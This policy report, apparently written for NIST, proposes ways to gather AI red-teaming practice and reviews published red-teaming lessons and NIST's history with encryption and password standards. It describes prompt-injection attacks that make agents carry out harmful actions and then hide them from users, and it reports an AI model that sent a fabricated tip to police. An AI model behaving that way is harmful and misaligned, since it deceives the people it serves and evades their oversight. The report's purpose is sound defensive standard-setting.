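The Frontier Model Forum has its own channel for developers to share information about threats to their models, dangerous capabilities, and vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks. This information must be far more specific than the Forum's public letter, since a company can't defend against a jailbreak it knows only in general terms. The Forum could be a useful go-between for a standards body by collecting its members' test results, removing their names and passing on the common findings, although these would not cover developers outside its membership.

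Incident reports reveal failures that developers' own tests missed. According to ExecutiveGov, the checklist for voluntary reports in CISA's playbook covers what happened, how it was detected, and which systems and users it affected. If reports also included how the system had been tested, a committee could begin to see which testing methods miss problems.

The October practices extend reporting to near-misses. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The practices encourage organisations to report both incidents and near-misses to NIST's centre and the NSA, after making any reports the law requires. Near-misses are likely to be more common than incidents, and a company should find them easier to admit because nobody has been harmed.

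The new definition of a control incident covers only actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, and the agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions. If an agent obeys a command that someone hid in a document, that is not a control incident, even though red teams spend much of their time looking for this kind of failure. A standards body would have to collect those cases separately, for example through CISA's playbook, which covers attacks.

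Reports can also arrive late. According to the TechRadar article, nobody noticed for 72 days that one of Anthropic's models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks but would not regulate anyone. The board might produce fuller accounts than companies write about themselves.

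### Why companies hold back

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed report may reveal how a product works, or describe an attack that still succeeds and that criminals could use. NIST could reduce both problems by letting a company submit a public summary and a confidential annex. US law already protects trade secrets that a company gives an agency under a cooperative research agreement, the kind consortium members sign. Technical methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential may also help, and the centre began working on these with OpenMined, a non-profit, in March 2026.

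Liability is harder to deal with. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts, insurers and government buyers to treat a published NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care, even if it is voluntary. An article in the National Law Review makes a similar prediction about the October practices. A company that describes its best work may therefore help set the standard by which a court later judges it, and admitting that its tests missed something could help a plaintiff. The same article notes that the October document does not address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, and advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate. This advice is sensible for companies, but following it would probably leave NIST with less material to draw on.

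Companies also worry that what they share voluntarily will lead to new duties. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority after an incident. The Forum warns governments not to design sharing schemes that trigger reporting obligations by accident. NIST is not a regulator, but companies may still want a written promise that it won't pass their answers to one.

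One model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats under its rules, and limits how regulators can use that information. It would probably cover sharing a method of stealing patient records through the booking assistant, but not a prompt that makes the assistant give dangerous medical advice. Congress gave the act an expiry date and let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025, so companies can't count on its protection indefinitely.

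Antitrust law limits the agreements competitors can make. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

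Competitors take on more antitrust risk if they jointly decide which test results should delay a release than if they only compare ways to attack a model, because a joint decision affects when customers get a product. It would be safer for each company to give its results to NIST separately and for NIST to propose any threshold. In November the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance on which kinds of test information competitors may exchange would probably be enough for this purpose.

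### Correcting for large firms

Large companies have the resources to answer every request and send someone to every workshop. The filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam list come mostly from companies and about a dozen trade associations. The list includes a few university groups and one US regulator, California's privacy agency, but no hospitals. Some companies are represented more than once. Microsoft, for example, sent its own reply and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which sent another.

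Only one filer, the app developers' trade association ACT, directly raised the danger that guidance written with the largest firms in mind could shut out small ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam think there is little sign of capture so far, because the companies that replied sell different parts of an agent system and want different things. Wallsten and Oh Lam worry more about NIST choosing one design. Several companies are already promoting their own methods of identifying agents, and the company whose method NIST chose would gain a lasting advantage. The same could happen if NIST wrote a red-teaming standard around one vendor's tool.

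NIST can correct for some of this when it reads the replies. It should group them by interest, so that a company and its trade associations aren't counted separately, and note when someone recommends a product they sell. It should give more weight to a detailed account of one test than to ten letters that endorse the method in general.

Other corrections require NIST to seek people out. It could interview small developers, hospitals, independent testers and organisations affected by an AI incident, and pay for their time where the law allows. A half-hour call would suit a company with six employees better than 24 written questions. During the call, NIST staff could fill in the same form that large companies complete themselves, which would make the answers comparable.

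### A form for collecting practice

The form below would cover one exercise at a time. Several of its questions come from criteria Heidari proposed at Carnegie Mellon, including the version under test, the assumed attacker, the team's access and the measure of success. The example is the hospital's booking assistant, with invented details.

The "what it missed" field will be the hardest for companies to answer, because they learn of a missed flaw only when someone else finds it. NIST should therefore ask that question again six months later. Respondents should be able to mark any answer confidential and to write "not known", which is more useful than a guess.

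| Field | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | What did the testers do, and what counted as success? | Four people tried to make the assistant reveal another patient's records. |
| Setting | Which version did they test, with which safeguards? Who was the assumed attacker, and what access and instructions did the team have? | The finished product, version 2.1, with all filters on. The team had a patient's login and could send referral letters. |
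| Cost | How many people, hours and attempts did it take, and how much money? | Twelve person-weeks, about 900 attempts and $60,000. |
| What it found | Which flaws did the team find, how serious were they, and did the developer fix them? | A message hidden in a referral letter made the assistant send out records. The developer restricted its access to them. |
| What it missed | What did the team leave out? Which flaws did anyone find later? | Nobody checked the training data. Two months after release, a clinic found that patients who shared a phone number could see each other's appointments. |
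| Evidence | What records exist, who may see them, and has anyone outside the company repeated the result? | The company kept transcripts and will show them to NIST in confidence. Its own staff repeated the attack in 9 of 20 attempts, but no outsider has tried. |

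## What red-teaming experience has shown

Nobody has yet collected a large set of forms like the one above, so for now a standards body would have to rely on what organisations have published. Developers have described their own testing, researchers have interviewed red teamers, and governments have helped to run public exercises. In one competition, 464 people attacked 13 models. These sources agree on much of the practical advice but contain little about what each method costs or misses. The companies with the most experience are describing their own work, so their advice needs checking against other evidence.

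### Starting from the harm

Microsoft has published the broadest record. It set up its AI red team in 2018, and between 2021 and October 2024 the team tested over 100 generative AI products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw eight lessons from this work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They advise teams to start with the harm that would matter most and work backwards to the ways someone might cause it. In their experience, this produces more useful findings than starting from a particular attack.

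The team describes each problem by the system, the actor, the steps taken, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. In one set of operations, the testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond to grief or thoughts of self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it. Under this approach, a red team would also test how a hospital's booking assistant responds when a patient asks it a sincere medical question.

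Starting from the harm also helps a team decide what to leave out. A small model that can't decode a disguised message won't follow instructions hidden in one, so testing it for that attack would waste time. But the same model may need much more testing if a hospital uses it to summarise patient records than if a novelist uses it to suggest plots.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends giving testers a starting hypothesis about what could go wrong, who would cause it and who would be harmed. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results, and outside experts then refine or widen the list. The priorities included natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

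Many red teams seem not to have decided whom they are trying to protect. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. When asked whom they were trying to protect, the interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers. One said teenagers, and another said only the customers of the company's shopping platform. Few had used user research to decide which harms to look for.

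### Testing the whole system

Microsoft's cases also support testing the finished product. In an AI video-processing application, the red team found an outdated software component that let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft report that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, which usually require full access to the model's internals. The most effective attacks tend to combine several weaknesses in a system. The claim about simple attacks is plausible, since real attackers also look for easy methods, but Microsoft doesn't publish success rates for the two kinds of attack. A standards body should therefore treat the claim as one company's experience.

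OpenAI's account also describes a trade-off in when outsiders test a model. If they test it before it has any safeguards, they can learn what it can do, but later changes may make their findings obsolete. If they wait for the released product, they can examine all of its protections, including the company's monitoring of accounts, but the public is already using it by then. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the right access depends on the purpose of the test. A developer with more than one purpose will probably need to test at more than one stage.

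Some government testers get other help besides models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute its internal policy on biological misuse and unreleased versions of its safeguards. It also switched off certain protections so that the testers could attack the others separately. This help saves time and makes a failure to find a flaw more informative, because the testers have advantages that a criminal would lack.

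According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, several other independent testers could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The system refused some of their prompts and sent others to an older, less capable model, and even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were testing. Some testers also withheld their own test questions because of Anthropic's data retention rules.

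Rerouting dangerous requests is a reasonable safeguard, and anyone testing the product should leave it on. But it makes a test of the underlying model nearly useless unless the developer tells testers when a request has been rerouted.

### Experts, crowds and the public

Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) compares the methods the company had tried, from working with child safety specialists to inviting the public to attack its models. Fortune (2024) reported that the public methods had the longest lists of benefits relative to their drawbacks, partly because participants learned from them, but that they offered more breadth than depth. Anthropic had earlier estimated that experts would need more than 100 hours with a model to assess its national-security risks, while participants at DEF CON had 50 minutes.

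Short sessions also affect what people look for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, the Heidari group's study of six exercises (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), found that testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get. A crowd can therefore produce thousands of examples of the same problem and leave harder problems untested.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three attempts in late 2024 to involve the public more systematically. The first was part of NIST's pilot of ARIA (Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI). Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models give harmful food advice, plan nonsensical trips or reveal the endings of films. These tasks were mild enough that organisers could invite the public with little risk of teaching them something harmful.

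The organisers then recruited red teamers for the in-person exercise at CAMLIS from the 30 highest ARIA scorers, divided them into two teams, and had them attack office software from four model owners. This is a sensible approach because an open round gives unknown people a chance to show their skill, and the best of them can then work on a harder problem.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the other exercise with Humane Intelligence. Participants from nine countries looked for cultural bias in nine languages, and the authority is using the results to develop new tests. In 2024, Anthropic had acknowledged a need for such work when it wrote that most of its red teaming was in English and reflected the perspective of people in the United States.

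Microsoft's results were more encouraging. Its team tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. But all four languages are widely used, and Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for languages with less training data. Refusing a harmful request in another language is also a different skill from recognising a local stereotype.

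The organisers of the three public exercises argue that other countries could copy them. But their paper doesn't give the number of flaws found or the cost of any exercise, so a government can't use it to judge whether 457 volunteers are better value than a small paid team.

### One competition, 13 models

Much better figures come from a competition that the AI security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts over three weeks to hijack AI agents through prompt injection, using emails, web pages and code files. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid this from the user in its final answer.

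Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. However, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and against Gemini in all 37. A buyer who saw only the 0.5% rate would probably not guess that Opus 4.5 had failed in so many scenarios.

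The overall success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only those submitted for judging. Participants could see the agent's answer before deciding whether to submit an attempt. Successes made up about 3% of all attempts but about 13% of the 67,634 submissions.

To make the comparison fair, the organisers hid the models' names and varied their order for each participant. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the paper's authors, which is a possible conflict of interest because all three companies had models in the competition. Hiding the names reduces this concern, as does using a program to check most of the harmful actions.

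The conditions mostly favoured the attackers, who could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they could plant only one message and couldn't adapt it as the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for such single-turn attacks, and warn against using them to measure security in real use. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier Gray Swan competition, describes a longer attack, in which someone used several messages to make an assistant disclose another patient's medical records.

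After the 2025 competition, the researchers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A team that uses only attacks found by testing weak models could therefore pass a strong model that should have failed.

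The competition also showed how much red-teaming results depend on individual skill. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the most widely successful family, which worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The size of a red team is therefore a poor guide to how hard it tested a system.

CAISI, NIST's testing centre, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own measurements and advise on future competitions. It also notes that more capable models were not always more secure. The correlation between capability and security was weak and could have arisen by chance, so a standard shouldn't let a company skip testing because its model scores well on other benchmarks.

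Gray Swan has continued the series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August. Repeated rounds are useful because models and attacks change quickly. If the scenarios also change, however, the rounds become less useful for measuring progress, since a better score might only mean the new scenarios were easier.

### People and automated tools

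Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all recommend combining human testers with automation. Anthropic describes a process in which experts first explore a danger by hand and learn which approaches work. A language model then produces hundreds or thousands of variations, which the company can reuse on later models. This method lets a few experts test much more, although the automated test will tend to miss whatever they overlooked.

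Microsoft built a tool called PyRIT to generate attacks and score the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found automated scoring adequate for simple judgments, such as whether an answer contains sexually explicit content, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they have needed specialists. Some tests also require tedious repetition. The team ran each prompt 50 times to look for gender bias in an image generator, but people still labelled the pictures by hand.

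The people Ren and colleagues interviewed were less satisfied with automation. Eleven of the 15 red teamers they asked had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on existing ones, which they said were inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One did use ChatGPT to write variations on false stories, which helped a small team keep up with a larger group of defenders.

This disagreement may partly reflect the companies' different resources and partly the age of the tools. By 2026, OpenAI was using intensive automated red teaming to find jailbreaks that work across many requests, and was improving its filters to catch them. Automation now seems well worth requiring for large-scale searches and repeat tests, but people still need to decide which harms matter and check the difficult answers.

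### Retesting after a fix

Microsoft's red team tested its Phi-3 models in several rounds, and the developers fixed problems between rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend this cycle because one fix can introduce a new problem. OpenAI has turned individual discoveries into permanent tests. For example, people testing GPT-4o noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice in its replies, and OpenAI built a test to detect this.

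In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and against new automated attacks. Both are necessary, because old attacks can show whether a known weakness has returned, but a developer that uses only old attacks may train its model to resist little else.

In OpenAI's main result, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the tests, and outsiders can't judge from the figure alone how difficult they were.

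Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking the model's safeguards. SecurityWeek reported that they spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. It also reported that someone claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after the release, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. Whether or not the claim was true, the earlier search had not ruled out a universal jailbreak.

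Developers also choose which results to emphasise in system cards, the long reports, containing many tests, that they publish with new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. However, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection and at handling the risk of self-harm, and that Anthropic had disclosed this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It found a similar pattern in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5.

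Both accounts of Mythos 5 can be correct, because a model can improve on one prompt injection test and get worse on another. By September, Anthropic was calling Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the external test. A standard could make such reports easier to read by requiring developers to list, in one place, every safety test on which a new model did worse than its predecessor.

### Pressure inside companies

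Published reports rarely explain how managers respond to bad news, but the people Ren and colleagues interviewed were more open about it. Eleven said that red teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. A serious flaw found that late can force a company to delay its product. One tester recalled a manager hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team found a way to interrupt a weather-prediction system, and the system's managers were furious and ordered the team to stop.

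Rules can also narrow red-teaming. One outside expert tested whether a government chatbot would repeat any term from a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would probably punish only the worst. If a standard has assessors check only a fixed list, some companies will test only what is on it.

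Red teamers often had little influence. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, even to people who spent their days looking at disturbing images. One interviewee said that managers had gradually moved women into checking AI-generated pornography after men objected or left. Microsoft and OpenAI both recommend support for testers, so the main problem is probably that companies have little reason to follow such advice.

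The study is small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. Some worked in universities, and the list of sensitive terms reflects Chinese rules, so the study can't show how common these problems are elsewhere. But late testing and pressure to meet a release date could arise in any company, and a standard that covers only technical methods would do little about them.

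### Where the lessons agree and conflict

The table below compares the main lessons. Agreement among developers mainly shows that a practice is workable, not that it is effective, because they read one another's reports and may copy the same untested idea.

| Lesson | Support | Conflict or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the harm and the likely attacker first | Bullwinkel and colleagues; Ahmad and colleagues; Feffer and colleagues | Many testers in Ren and colleagues' study had no clear idea whom they were protecting. |
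| Bring in outside experts | Ahmad and colleagues; Anthropic | Psychologists in Ren and colleagues' study misjudged how people would react to questions from an AI therapist. |
| Combine people and automation | Bullwinkel and colleagues; Ahmad and colleagues; Anthropic | Most testers in Ren and colleagues' study did not rely on the tools available to them. |
| Test the whole system | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues also see value in testing a model before it has safeguards. |
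| Retest after fixes | Bullwinkel and colleagues; OpenAI | Old attacks become less useful as models change. |
| Invite the public | *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* | Anthropic found more breadth than depth, and a few skilled people had a large effect on the Gray Swan results. |
| Publish what testers find | Feffer and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues warn that details of a new attack can help criminals. |
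| Prefer simple attacks to optimised ones | Bullwinkel and colleagues | This rests on Microsoft's word. |
| Expect safety training in English to carry over to other languages | Bullwinkel and colleagues | This rests on Microsoft's tests of one family of models in four languages. |

A public summary with a confidential annex would resolve most of the conflict over publication. Feffer and colleagues point out that costs are fairly safe to publish, yet none of the six exercises they studied had a complete cost figure.

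### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Feffer and colleagues also make the best-known criticism of AI red teaming. They argue that when companies and officials present it as an answer to every AI risk, they come close to practising "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. In all six exercises they studied, the testers found problematic behaviour, but none of the developers decided against releasing the model. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of that behaviour, and the follow-up was often unclear.

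Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and found little agreement on what red teaming meant. Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone would reject, such as leaks of private information. They think this balance is wrong, though a government could reasonably want tests for both kinds of risk.

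Feffer and colleagues object to treating red teaming as proof of safety when the exercise is loosely defined, a narrower criticism than their paper's title suggests. They write that in every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Some of their evidence is now out of date, because a developer has since held back a model after testing it. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available and instead gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. But Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's greatly increased capabilities, which is different from a red team stopping a release by breaking the model's safeguards.

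Reporting and follow-up have also improved. Anthropic now includes sections on external red teaming and a live bug bounty in a system card, and OpenAI repeats old attacks on new models. Dziemian and colleagues published the number of attempts, the rules for success and the main limits of their competition. Outsiders can examine and dispute those choices, which they could not do for much of the work that Feffer and colleagues reviewed.

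Other parts of the criticism still hold. The report on the CAMLIS exercise remains unpublished, and the managers in the interview study wanted the red team to lose. Developers can decide how much to disclose and what to do about a bad result. Even Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, say that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold companies accountable for the risks it uncovers.

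Feffer and colleagues propose that every report should at least include the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did about the findings, and which other tests it ran. They also propose that companies name any important risks the testers knowingly left out. A company that had tested its product properly could supply all this without much trouble.

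## Choosing which practices to adopt: lessons from encryption and password standards

Agreement among developers doesn't show that a red-teaming practice works, so a standards body needs a better way to choose. A poor practice does more damage once such a body endorses it, because many more organisations then copy it. NIST has learned this from its own security standards. It approved a random-number generator that the NSA could probably predict, and for 13 years its password advice encouraged rules that did little for security. But it also chose a good encryption method through an open competition.

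### AES: an open competition

In the mid-1990s, US agencies and banks encrypted data with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which dated from the 1970s. Its secret keys were only 56 bits long, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours by trying them in turn. The government had already offered another cipher, SKIPJACK, but it kept the design classified and added a way for agents with a court order to recover the keys. Five outside experts inspected SKIPJACK and found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid, who led the work on the next standard at NIST, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that their report changed few minds.

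For that standard, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), NIST invited people anywhere in the world to submit ciphers and to try to break the ones submitted. NIST announced the plan in January 1997 and discussed its draft criteria at a public workshop in April, before it asked for entries. The 73 attendees favoured keys of 128 and 256 bits, which helped NIST avoid another long argument about key length. Few academics came, so NIST held its later meetings alongside conferences that cryptographers already attended. About 200 people came to the first of these.

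NIST's criteria put security first, then licence fees, speed and memory use, and then features such as simplicity and how well a cipher ran on different devices. NIST offered no prize money, only the honour of winning and a good subject for research papers. It received 21 entries by the June 1998 deadline and accepted the 15 that were complete.

By the following spring, cryptographers had claimed major attacks on five of the 15 candidate ciphers. NIST staff confirmed the attacks on two of these, LOKI97 and MAGENTA, and a weakness in a third (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999, *Status Report on the First Round*). At a conference in Rome, participants filled in a form on which ciphers should go forward. Rijndael, from two Belgian cryptographers, got 77 votes in favour and one against, while LOKI97 got one in favour and 86 against. The five most popular ciphers all became finalists, but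 NIST treated the vote as unofficial and published its own assessment of every candidate.

NIST received 136 sets of comments on the finalists and posted them online. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) addresses each of the main disputes. Some people wanted NIST to give each cipher a numerical score. The selection team declined because many of the criteria were subjective and nobody agreed on how to weight them. Others wanted several winners, or a backup in case someone broke the first. The team chose one cipher, partly because companies expected customers to require them to implement every approved cipher, at extra cost.

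The team also considered ranking the finalists by how close anyone had come to breaking them. A cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often attack a version with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full version has. Nechvatal and colleagues used these results but warned that the results were biased against the ciphers that people had studied most. A red-teaming standard that ranked models by their number of known flaws would likewise favor the developers who had tested least.

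NIST judged all five finalists secure enough and in October 2000 chose Rijndael for its overall combination of security, speed and flexibility. After another 90 days of public comment, it published the final standard in late 2001. Nobody has publicly broken the full cipher since. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had sped up an attack on a version with seven of the ten rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack is still far from practical.

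### HAWK: a flaw found before deployment

The same model did much more damage to HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. In 2022 NIST asked for more signature schemes that could resist quantum computers, and by May 2026 HAWK was one of nine left. NIST had publicly cautioned that HAWK rested on "relatively novel security assumptions" that researchers needed to understand better, according to a message in the mailing-list thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

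Mythos Preview found the weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work cost about $100,000 at customer prices. The model discovered a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version of HAWK, exploiting it cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended strength, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

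Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. According to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), a cryptographer on NIST's mailing list confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. The designers had known about the attack for weeks, so the decision was less hasty than it looks. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page still lists HAWK, with a note that its team withdrew it. No company had to replace any equipment, because HAWK was not yet in use.

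This is how an open process should work, but it nearly failed. Experts had reviewed HAWK over two years and two rounds without finding the symmetry. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) also refuted a separate claim in HAWK's specification, about what happens when an attacker registers a specially made key. Surviving an attack is therefore evidence of security only against the attackers who tried. A committee should repeat the test when better attackers become available, which now happens every few months as new AI models are released.

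### Dual_EC_DRBG: advice from an interested expert

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can predict. Computers make these keys with a random-number generator, which expands a short secret seed into a long stream of numbers. In June 2006 NIST approved four such generators in its publication SP 800-90. The NSA had designed and promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. It was roughly a thousand times slower than the others, so engineers had little technical reason to choose it.

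Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, which NIST published in the standard. At each step, the generator multiplies *P* by its current secret number and takes the x-coordinate of the result as its new secret, *s*. It then multiplies *Q* by *s*, drops 16 bits from the x-coordinate of that result, and outputs the rest.

In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short conference talk called *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*. They pointed out that whoever chose the points *P* and *Q* might know a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. That person could take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for its missing bits, one of which would lead to the point *sQ*. Multiplying *sQ* by *e* gives *sP*, whose x-coordinate is the generator's next secret. With about 32 bytes of output, the attacker could predict every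 later number and work out the keys.

Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone, because nobody can tell from the points alone whether whoever chose them knows *e*. The usual way to remove such a suspicion is to generate the points by a public procedure that leaves no room for a hidden choice. John Kelsey of NIST had asked about this during the drafting. In a 2004 email that NIST later released, a consultant replied that the NSA had rejected generating *Q* this way and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

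NIST still included the generator in its January 2012 edition. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had put a back door in it. NIST advised people that month to stop using it and withdrew its support in April 2014, more than six years after the talk. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reports that few used the generator because experts had long distrusted it. But RSA Security had made it the default in a toolkit for programmers, so some people relied on it without choosing it.

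NIST then asked seven outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to review how the generator had got into the standard. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, their main conclusion was that NIST had ignored concerns raised in 2006 because it lacked expertise in parts of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much.

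*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, made recommendations based on the experts' reports. The committee wanted NIST to hire more technical staff, document its work openly, involve more outside cryptographers, and hold open competitions where appropriate. NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice, but it had to be able to assess that advice "and reject it when warranted". The committee also told NIST's managers to seek changes to any rule on working with the NSA that made it harder for NIST to judge independently.

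The reviewers had trouble finding out what had happened. NIST had done a technical review but no formal investigation, and the process document it gave them was its first attempt to write down how it made cryptographic standards, after more than 35 years of making them. A committee that records its reasons at the time, including any objections it rejects, gives later reviewers much more to work with. It also has to record awkward questions, such as where *Q* came from, where others can see that they went unanswered.

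The NSA had more cryptographic expertise than anyone else in government, but it also had an interest in reading other people's messages. Because of this conflict, NIST's managers worried during the AES competition that if the NSA entered a cipher and won, people might think NIST had rigged the result. The NSA chose not to enter.

### Password rules: good intentions and little data

NIST's early advice on passwords rested on very little evidence, though it had no hidden sponsor. An appendix to its 2004 *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (SP 800-63), by William Burr, Donna Dodson and Tim Polk, estimated password strength in bits, with each extra bit doubling the number of guesses an attacker would need. It gave the first character four bits and each of the next seven two bits, so an eight-character password had 18 bits. If a system required capital letters and non-alphabetic characters,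 the appendix added as many as six bits, which assumed that the rule could make a password 64 times harder to guess.

These figures came from research on how predictable English text is. Burr and his co-authors wrote that they had wanted data on real passwords, but system administrators were reluctant to share it. In 2017 Burr told the Wall Street Journal that NIST's own administrators had refused to show him their data, and that he regretted much of his advice.

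The data eventually came from breaches, including the 2009 theft of 32 million unencrypted passwords from RockYou, a company that made apps for social networks. In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues (2010) ran guessing programs against these and other leaked passwords and found that NIST's estimates poorly predicted how well passwords resisted guessing. When a system requires a capital letter and a digit, many people put the capital first and the digit last, and guessing programs try those patterns early.

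Many organisations also made people change their passwords every few months. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied more than 7,700 old accounts at the University of North Carolina, whose users had been required to change their passwords every three months. Given one of a user's earlier passwords and unlimited guesses, they could work out a later one within seconds in 41% of cases. For 17% of accounts, about five guesses at the login page would have been enough. They tested only attackers who already had an old password, but those are the attackers that forced changes are meant to keep out.

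Length turned out to be more useful than complexity. In *Guess Again (and Again and Again)*, Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues (2012) collected 12,000 passwords created under different rules. Against an attacker who could make a very large number of guesses, passwords that only had to be at least 16 characters long did better than eight-character passwords that had to include capitals, digits and symbols.

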